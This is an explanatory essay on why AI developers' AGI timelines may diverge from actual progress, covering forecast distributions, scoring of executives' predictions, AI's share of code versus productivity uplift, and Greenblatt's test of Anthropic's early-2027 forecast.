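# Why AI developers' AGI timelines may differ from actual progress, and how sceptics estimate the time left

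## What an AGI timeline says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work, and an AGI timeline is an estimate of when such AI will exist. Published timelines differ by decades. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME magazine that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed a panel of experts that spring, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median estimate for AGI as 2050.

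The two answers belong to somewhat different questions. Altman's date is when OpenAI decides that one of its own models, perhaps one the public has never used, is AGI, while the panel's is when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The panel's 2050 also assumes that this agreement comes before 2100. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and 2050 as the median if it does come, believes there is a 40% chance by 2050, so her median without that assumption is later. Wording therefore accounts for part of the 24-year gap, but is unlikely to account for all of it. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. A system that plainly did so would presumably convince most of a panel within a few years.

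### A distribution over dates

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a full timeline is a probability distribution over years. It must define the event clearly enough that people could later agree whether it had happened. The table below shows an invented forecast made at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end | Hazard (chance per year if it has not arrived yet) |
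|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| 2029 | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| 2030 | 10% | 34% | 13% |
| 2031 | 9% | 43% | 14% |
| 2032 | 7% | 50% | 12% |
| 2033–2040 | 26% | 76% | about 9% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% | 88% | about 3% |
| After 2060, or never | 12% | | |

The median is the date with half the probability before it, here the end of 2032. The mode is the single most likely year, here 2029. The distribution is lopsided because AGI could arrive long after the forecast is made but not before it, so the mode comes earlier than the median. Naming the mode is a weak claim, because this forecaster also thinks there is a 76% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2029. The tail is the probability on very late dates, here 24% after 2040.

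The hazard is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. It equals the year's probability divided by the probability left after the earlier years: h(t) = p(t) / (1 − F(t−1)), where p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t and F(t−1) is the chance that it has arrived by the end of the year before. For 2031 the hazard is 9 / 66, or about 14%, and for 2029 it is 12 / 88, which is the same. So although the forecast peaks in 2029, the forecaster thinks AGI is just as likely to arrive in 2031 as in 2029, if in each case it hasn't arrived earlier.

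Suppose that 2029 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. She drops the first three rows and scales up the rest. Her most likely year becomes 2030, and her median moves from 2032 to 2036 (if the 26% for 2033–2040 is spread evenly across those years). A later date therefore doesn't prove bad faith, or even a changed mind. But this doesn't excuse someone who gave 90% to the years up to 2029.

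Real distributions have much the same shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo is forecasting when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord forecasts a more demanding event, the arrival of AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

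Ord thinks that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of one distribution. The invented forecaster can truthfully say both that AGI could be here within three years (24%) and that it will more likely come after 2030 than before (66%). That reconciles some disputes, though hardly the one between Altman and the panel, since no single distribution has half its probability before 2027 and also half after 2050. Ord recommends that most people hold a broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree so much. This seems right for an onlooker who has to plan, but almost no outcome could show that a forecast of 3 to 100 years was wrong.

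### Forecasts, possibilities, goals and claims of arrival

Company leaders rarely publish a distribution. They make remarks in interviews and blog posts, and only some of these remarks are forecasts.

A forecast has the form "we expect X by date D". If it includes a probability, anyone can score it. The commonly used Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. One forecast is too little to judge a forecaster by, but a long run of them shows whether the events they rate at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Altman's remark about the end of 2026 is a forecast of this form, with a firm date. He gave no probability, but "expects" has to mean better than even odds.

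Two problems can still make a prediction hard to score. First, reporters may change the strength of a remark. eWeek wrote that Altman "expects" such a system, while Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reported that he gave an assurance that OpenAI will have one. Second, the predicted event may be too vague to be proved wrong. In late 2025 Altman told the newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", as Fortune reported. The date and the confidence are clear, but the capability is vague, since a chess program already does things that people cannot. At an Amazon conference in early December 2026, he said that what people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, which is also too vague to test. Business Standard carried that remark in *AI progress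 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

A statement of possibility has the form "X could come as early as D". In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Fortune (2025) also quoted him as calling superintelligence possible "in a few thousand days". Counting from that month, two thousand days end in mid-2030 and five thousand in 2038. That range is wide, but the word "could" is a bigger problem. It is true whether the probability is 5% or 60%, so no outcome contradicts it. Checking how often the events a person says "could" happen do happen would test how that person uses the word, but it would not test any single statement.

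Small changes of wording move a statement across this line. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he wrote that AI systems comparable to a new state full of highly intelligent people would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". Ord quotes both and treats the later one as a clarification. If 2027 ends without such systems, that will count against the January remark but will not refute the February one, which will be tested by whether they exist by the end of 2030. Even the January remark is weaker than it sounds if Amodei was giving the mode of his forecast, as in the example of the invented forecaster's 76%.

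An internal goal is a different kind of timeline. Altman has said that OpenAI aims to have an AI assistant that does research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher that works entirely on its own by March 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*. Outsiders can check whether the company meets a goal, but they can't infer a probability from it, because managers often choose a date that the team will probably miss in order to hurry the work along. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, was vaguer when he estimated that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI, which is neither an 80% probability nor a date. As Infobae points out, no scale exists for measuring such a distance, and the last 20% may take longer than the rest.

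A developer may also claim that AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In July, Altman had gone further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Fortune (2026) explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Yet in August Altman still placed AGI some months ahead, although the singularity would normally be expected to come after AGI.

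A claim that AGI has arrived describes the present, so it can be tested by measuring the system against a definition of AGI, but it can't be scored as a forecast. If a company forecasts "a system that we would call AGI", however, it can make the forecast come true by announcing that it has one.

### Time horizon, doubling time and uplift

Arguments about dates usually start from measured progress, and three quantities come up often. One is the time horizon, a measure made well known by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models handle long tasks. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A 50% time horizon of eight hours means that a model succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a professional eight hours, though the model itself may take minutes.

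The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin puts it at about seven months for the years up to mid-2024 and about four months since. At four months per doubling, the horizon grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. The choice of rate can move a forecast date by years. Going from a working day (8 hours) to a working year (about 2,000 hours) takes eight doublings, which would take two years and eight months at the faster rate and four years and eight months at the slower one.

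Wiblin gives several reasons not to read a horizon of a working year as meaning that AI can do a year of anyone's job. The tasks are clearly specified and come from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, probably the work that AI does best. The people who set the human times were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time on some tasks. A 50% success rate is also low for anyone who hopes to replace staff. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at its 50% horizon always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so more attempts help only with the middle third.

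Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up people's work, and it can't be interpreted without knowing which work was measured. If a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code and AI makes the coding four times as fast, work that used to take her 100 hours takes 70, with 10 spent on coding and 60 on everything else. Her uplift is 4 in coding but about 1.4 in research. Even if the coding took no time at all, her research uplift would only reach 1.7. Wiblin makes the same point about AI companies, where coding takes up less and less of the staff's time as AI takes it over, and where the messier parts of research could lag behind by many years. Uplift matters to timelines because AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time. A large uplift in coding alone would shorten it much less than the same uplift across all research.

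### Short, medium and long

From here on, a short timeline means a median before 2030, a medium one means a median from 2030 to 2040, and a long one means a median after 2040. These cut-offs are arbitrary and put some dissimilar forecasts in the same class. Kokotajlo's timeline, with a median of 2030, is only just medium, but it is in the same class as Ord's. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a long timeline because his median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

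"Short" and "long" timelines meant something else not long ago. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an April 2025 essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. She wrote that it used to be bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of the century. Her example is an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was above 10%. At the time, some people thought the technology might arrive within a couple of decades and that preparation should begin, while others thought it would not and that preparing was a waste of time. In Ord's summary of the essay, "short" once meant 10 to 20 years, and "long" meant no sign of AGI for 30 years, if it came this century at all. By 2025, many defenders of long timelines were saying 10 or 20 years.

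If a forecaster in 2026 gives a median of 2042, her timeline is 16 years. That is long by the current cut-offs but would have been short by the older usage. It is fair to call her a sceptic compared with Altman, but she may still think AGI is a pressing matter.

A small part of this shift comes from the passing of time, because a fixed date gets a year closer every year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a graph by 80,000 Hours that Ord reproduces. The passing of time accounts for only 5 of the 45 years lost, and the other 40 came from forecasters changing their minds. A revision that large suggests that at least one of the two forecasts was badly off. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates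 and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

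## What developers forecast and what happened

Heads of AI companies have also made predictions with nearer deadlines, and enough of those deadlines have passed to check the results. The table below lists eleven statements. Sam Altman's remark about agents is from his blog post *Reflections* (2025). Dario Amodei's two remarks of March 2025 are from the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces the post in which Altman set OpenAI's two research goals. Elon Musk made his 2024 forecast in a livestreamed interview with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The wording is from *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024).

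Four statements from 2025 are quoted second-hand from *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's yearly grading of AI forecasts: Musk's later one, Mark Zuckerberg's, Mustafa Suleyman's and OpenAI's on discoveries. Fortune (2026) paraphrased Amodei's remark of January 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Kind | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk (xAI) | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Forecast | End of 2025 | Missed |
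| January 2025 | Altman (OpenAI) | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change companies' output | Possibility | End of 2025 | Partly met, in programming |
| March 2025 | Amodei (Anthropic) | "in three to six months", AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | Forecast | September 2025 | Missed; about half at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Amodei | In twelve months AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | Possibility | March 2026 | Not reached; over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
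| 2025 | Musk | Superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | Forecast | End of 2026 | Not met by September 2026 |
| 2025 | Zuckerberg (Meta) | In 12 to 18 months AI will write "most of the code" for Meta's coding-agent projects | Forecast | 2026 | Unsettled |
| 2025 | Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | AI that can act "over infinitely long time horizons" | Forecast | End of 2026 | Not testable as worded |
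| 2025 | OpenAI | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | Forecast | 2026 | Met |
| October 2025 | Altman | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Goal | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | Altman | "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | Goal | March 2028 | Open |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish in 6 to 12 months | Possibility | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |

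Elsewhere in the 2024 interview, Musk allowed slightly more time, saying that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*. The forecast was wrong even with the later deadline of April 2026. Two months after that date, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still described large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Taylor graded the forecast "mostly false" and noted that it is hard to grade because an AI system can beat everyone at one task and fail at an easy one.

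In 2025 Musk postponed his forecast date by a year and went from "probably" to "for sure". The passing of a year could justify the later date, but not the added confidence. If anything, his new standard was harder to meet, since it required AI to be smarter than any human at anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September 2026 people at the company were still deciding which research ideas to pursue, which they would hardly need to do if they had such a system.

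Altman's sentence about agents is harder to grade, because he wrote "may". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard, lists it as a miss. The computer scientist Cal Newport largely agrees in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*. He accepts that agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become good at multi-step programming tasks, but says nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work. In one example, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport also quotes OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, who had promised more concretely that ChatGPT would do things like fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms.

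Still, programmers are part of the workforce. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer produced stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. So agents changed the output of at least one company, although that company also makes the agents. The scorecard rates the forecast as "missed", even though the forecast said "may" rather than "will".

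### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He then said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, a possibility that people often conflate with his 90% forecast. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions.

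He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all professional programming, he was far off, since even in January 2026 AI wrote only about 30% of the code at Microsoft, according to Fortune. He was closer if he meant Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the forecast, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning lines that staff added to a shared codebase. On a minority of teams the share was around 90%. Counting every script that was run once and thrown away would bring the company-wide figure closer to 90% than to 50%, but people don't usually count such scripts as code that an engineer has written. The estimate is rough because it draws on public remarks and private conversations with staff.

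Some programmers outside the AI companies had also passed 90% by then. Willison (2025) quoted Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, who estimated that AI had written more than 90% of one component at his new company. His estimate covered only that component, not all of the code.

Amodei's account of the result was more favourable. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff pressed him, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research was more troubled by this exchange than by the missed deadline, because journalists repeated the first answer without the qualification. It read the forecast as giving AI about a 65% chance of reaching the mark within six months. A failed 65% forecast has a Brier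 score of 0.42, which is poor but ordinary for a single forecast.

The share went on rising after the deadline, at least at Anthropic:

| When | Whose code | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Anthropic, merged code | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| About October 2025 | Anthropic, merged code | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | Fortune |
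| January 2026 | Microsoft | About 30% | Fortune |
| Reported in January 2026 | Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub | 29% | Fortune |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, merged code | Over 80% | Anthropic |

"Over 80%" may or may not mean 90%, so fourteen months after Amodei spoke, his own company had not clearly reached the level he had expected within six. Redwood Research had guessed that it would take nine to fifteen months, which now looks about right or slightly too short. But anyone who expected the share to stay near its early 2025 level was much further off than Amodei. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) shows how opinion had moved. Its writer had put the anniversary in his calendar expecting to laugh at the forecast, but when the day came he called Amodei's remarks "too facile" rather than simply wrong.

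### Why the share of code is not uplift

Someone who hears that AI writes 90% of a company's code may conclude that its engineers now work ten times as fast. That doesn't follow, because coding is only part of their job and they also have to direct and check what the AI writes. Let c be the share of an engineer's time that used to go on writing code, s the share of that code that AI now writes, and r the time she needs to direct and check the AI's code, as a fraction of the time she would have taken to write it herself. If she produces the same work as before, then:

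uplift = 1 / (1 − c × s × (1 − r))

If an engineer used to spend 40% of her time writing code, AI now writes 90% of that code, and checking it takes half as long as writing it, she saves 18% of her time and works about 1.2 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.18)). These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the 20–40% speed-up that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves in autumn 2025, when Claude was probably writing most of the code they merged, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

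AI also raises its share of code by adding code that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For every 100 lines this engineer merged in 2024, she now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, she writes the other 160 herself, which is more than before. If Claude writes 90%, she writes 80, slightly fewer than before. Either way, most of Claude's lines add to her earlier output rather than replace it.

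Some of the additions are valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so it did not save the company four years of staff time.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, than they would without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Faster coding alone can't make someone four times as productive if she used to spend 40% of her time coding, so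 either Claude had also sped up much of the rest of the job, or the staff were overestimating, or both.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced the two research goals in a livestream in late October 2025. He called an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The next day he wrote in a post, "We may totally fail at this goal." When asked in the livestream when AGI would arrive, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and said OpenAI would rather aim for an automated researcher and define what that means, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported. A narrower target should be easier to check, but he didn't say in the post what an intern would have to be able to do, only that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that AI models run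 on.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its research intern goal "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company collected the data itself and used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. It calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

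Its most quoted figure is that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher's use of agents, modest in January, had risen to more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a workday to the count.

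Success rates, which bear more directly on the claim, rose between January and July, though people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Human interns also need supervision, so the model could still be called an intern. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information before the announcement that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He works for the company, but he did at least compare the model directly with human interns.

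The announcement also does not look like pure promotion. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at the same time calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The claim to have built an intern is plausible, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had published its definition in October 2025 and let someone else run the test. OpenAI could still do both for the automated researcher, which it says it is on the way to building by March 2028.

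### Forecasts that came true or were too cautious

The only forecast marked as a hit on AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard is that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold, and an OpenAI model got the same score. The forecast comes from a bet between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, rather than from the head of a company. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought a gold medal more likely than Christiano did, and he may still have thought it unlikely.

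Other forecasts about test performance also held up. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours by about March 2026, according to Anthropic, so by that measure his forecast came true a few months early. In late 2025, Redwood Research argued that Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 was too early. It extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but METR had measured at least that for Claude Mythos Preview by June. Taylor also marks one of her own forecasts as too cautious. In 2023 she expected AI to still fail in 2025 at some word puzzle that people find easy, such as composing a 20-word sequence with a set pattern of repetitions.

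OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 had probably come true by April. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but OpenAI had forecast only very small discoveries.

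Amodei also claims a good record over a longer period. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both happened, though the claim that they predicted this rests on his own recollection. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". An error of that size is small for a forecast made in 2019, but it is longer than the entire period covered by a six-month forecast.

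### What a list of misses can show

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August 2026, with one hit and four misses. Three of the misses were forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei. These results don't show that company heads are wrong most of the time, because the scorecard collects the "loudest" predictions, and people tend to remember a loud prediction because it was extreme. Even in a random sample, one hit in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72% (95% confidence interval).

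The forecasts that can already be checked are also a biased sample, because most had short deadlines, and people who set short deadlines tend to expect fast progress. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded had overestimated AI, and she warns of the same selection effect. A list like this can show that a particular forecast failed and whether the speaker admitted it, but not how often forecasts fail, because nobody has counted the ones left off the list.

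Calculating a forecaster's success rate requires recording every forecast in advance and then grading them all. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does this with its own predictions for the coming year. It made 69 from 2018 to 2025 and graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, so 48% were fully right. No head of an AI company has published a comparable record. The report selects and grades its own predictions, so 48% is not a standard for Amodei or Altman, but it suggests that getting only about half of one's year-ahead forecasts fully right is unremarkable.

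The forecasts listed above that came true mostly concern tests and controlled experiments, while two of the best-known failures, on agents and on code, concern the use of AI at work. This makes sense, because companies can be slow to adopt a tool even if it works. But the sample is small, and some forecasts about ability also failed, including Musk's 2024 forecast. Taylor lists another, that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score she found was 37.2%.

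Graders can also create the pattern by how they choose to measure outcomes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that it would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The headcount is a fair test of his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

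## A worked test: Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

When Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined Anthropic's forecast in November 2025, he knew of no other AI company with an official timeline. The forecast is for "powerful AI", Dario Amodei's term for what others might call AGI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* summarises it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such an AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do through a computer. It would work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and its developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

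In March 2025 Anthropic published a slightly different list in a blog post. It required abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners and left out the millions of copies. Like the essay, it included control of laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Both versions describe an AI well beyond one that could do a typical office job.

### The wordings and their odds

Amodei and Anthropic worded the forecast in at least four ways within six months. The first wording in the table comes from the essay, the second from Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit, the third from its response to the US government's request for advice on an AI Action Plan (Anthropic, 2025), and the fourth from the blog post about that response. The last column is an interpretation, since Anthropic attached no numbers to the wordings.

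| Date | Wording | Chance it implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", but could also "take much longer" | Anything above a few per cent by mid-2027 |
| February 2025 | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | Unclear for mid-2027; perhaps 95% by the end of 2030 |
| 6 March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Perhaps 25% by mid-2027 |
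| March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Above 50% by mid-2027 |

The blog post credits its forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei made a much weaker claim there. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took the essay as an admission that he had no clear timeline. The post also makes a stronger claim than the submission it describes. "Could" became "expect", and "2027" became "early 2027", which cuts the window from about fifteen months to about seven (if "late 2026" starts in October and "early 2027" ends in April). These differences may just be carelessness, but the post is the version that people quote as Anthropic's forecast.

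The submission is cautious in some places but not in its introduction, which states that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thinks that sentence implies a probability of maybe 80% by then, and so probably a fairly high one by mid-2027, though he allows that a person could write it while thinking powerful AI by early 2027 only 25% likely.

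A single probability distribution could fit most of these statements, for example one with 50% by early 2027, 80% by January 2029 and 95% by the end of 2030. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, a forecaster with this distribution still has 45 of her remaining 50 percentage points on the period up to the end of 2030. If she has learned nothing else, she should still be 90% confident that powerful AI will arrive by then. A miss in 2027 would therefore not refute the Paris statement.

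For his test, Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. His own was 6%. He doubted that most of the company's staff agreed with the forecast, and knew of nobody there with such a short timeline except Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder. Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that something like the forecast was still Anthropic's view.

The outcome alone may not do much to decide between Anthropic's 50% forecast and Greenblatt's 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027, the Brier scores will be 0.25 for Anthropic and 0.004 for Greenblatt, but he gave that outcome only about 1.9 times the probability that Anthropic did (94% against 50%). Someone who began by finding the two forecasts equally credible should end up only about 65% in favour of his. If powerful AI does arrive, his score will be 0.88 and that person should move heavily towards Anthropic's forecast.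 This is one reason to look for earlier signs. Another is that anyone preparing for powerful AI in early 2027 can't wait until then to find out whether it will arrive.

### Three criteria and a deadline

Greenblatt asked what powerful AI could automate, because no exam can settle whether an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. By his first criterion, it could advance AI research and development (R&D) with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as the field would advance with human researchers. Second, in most relevant fields of scientific R&D, it could take over virtually all the work that people can do remotely at any one company, once it had learned the context. Third, it could automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. There might not be enough chips to automate all of these jobs at once, but he thought Amodei's description implied enough copies of the AI to do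 perhaps a quarter of such work in America.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI was obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous because he thinks "early 2027" most naturally ends in April. If AI could automate AI research but not biology or accounting, the forecast would be neither clearly wrong nor fulfilled. The forecast also does not require a public release, so a company could have powerful AI in July 2027 without outsiders knowing, although Greenblatt expects strong evidence would become public soon afterwards.

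Anthropic has not adopted these criteria. Amodei could reply that each copy would be as clever as a Nobel Prize winner, but a research company also needs people who think differently from one another, and millions of copies of one model might all think alike. Such an AI could do any single job without being able to replace a whole company. Greenblatt considers this reading of the forecast and rejects it because it fits badly with "a country of geniuses". He is probably right about what Amodei meant, but Anthropic could still use the ambiguity to dispute that the forecast was wrong.

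### Working back from March 2027

Apart from Amodei's remarks about code, Greenblatt could find no predictions from Anthropic for the months before powerful AI, so he derived some. He started from the scenario *AI 2027*, which reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had placed it in June 2025, about four months behind. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, the same progress would have to happen in 17 months, about 60% of the time. He therefore compressed the scenario's schedule to 60% of its length and adjusted some of the numbers by judgement.

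| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes, by the time a person needs | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours | |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day | Engineers write very little code by hand |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks | AI usually succeeds at writing production-ready software for running a large model on a particular chip |
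| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months | AI can do a junior research engineer's job with some management, and usually notices when it has failed |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | All, or nearly all | Research engineering is virtually fully automated |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | All, or nearly all | AI R&D is virtually fully automated |
| March 2027 | Not applicable | All, or nearly all | Powerful AI |

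The speed-up covers a research engineer's whole job, including design and meetings. A 5x speed-up means AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work five times as fast. The tasks are a random sample of those done inside an AI company. The person who sets the human time has the right skills but no special knowledge of the project.

Anthropic never agreed to this path, and progress that fell short of it would not strictly refute the forecast. Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress, so someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could still hold to the forecast after a slow 2026. But Amodei usually makes a different argument, that existing trends are enough.

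### Greenblatt's reasons for 6%

Greenblatt expected progress over the next year or two to be three to four times slower than on this path. He expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where the path put it in March 2026, speeding up engineers about 1.75 times and completing most tasks that take nearly a day. He still thought systems at least as capable as powerful AI were more likely than not within ten years, so he was not especially sceptical about AI in general.

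His main reason was that the path required progress far above trend. The trend in METR's time horizons implied that AI would still be far from fully automating engineering at the end of 2026. He expected AI to do worse on real work inside a company than on METR's tasks, so his working assumption was to halve METR's time horizons when estimating those for internal engineering work. He also thought AI would need at least another year to reach the top of several coding benchmarks that are much easier than an engineer's job.

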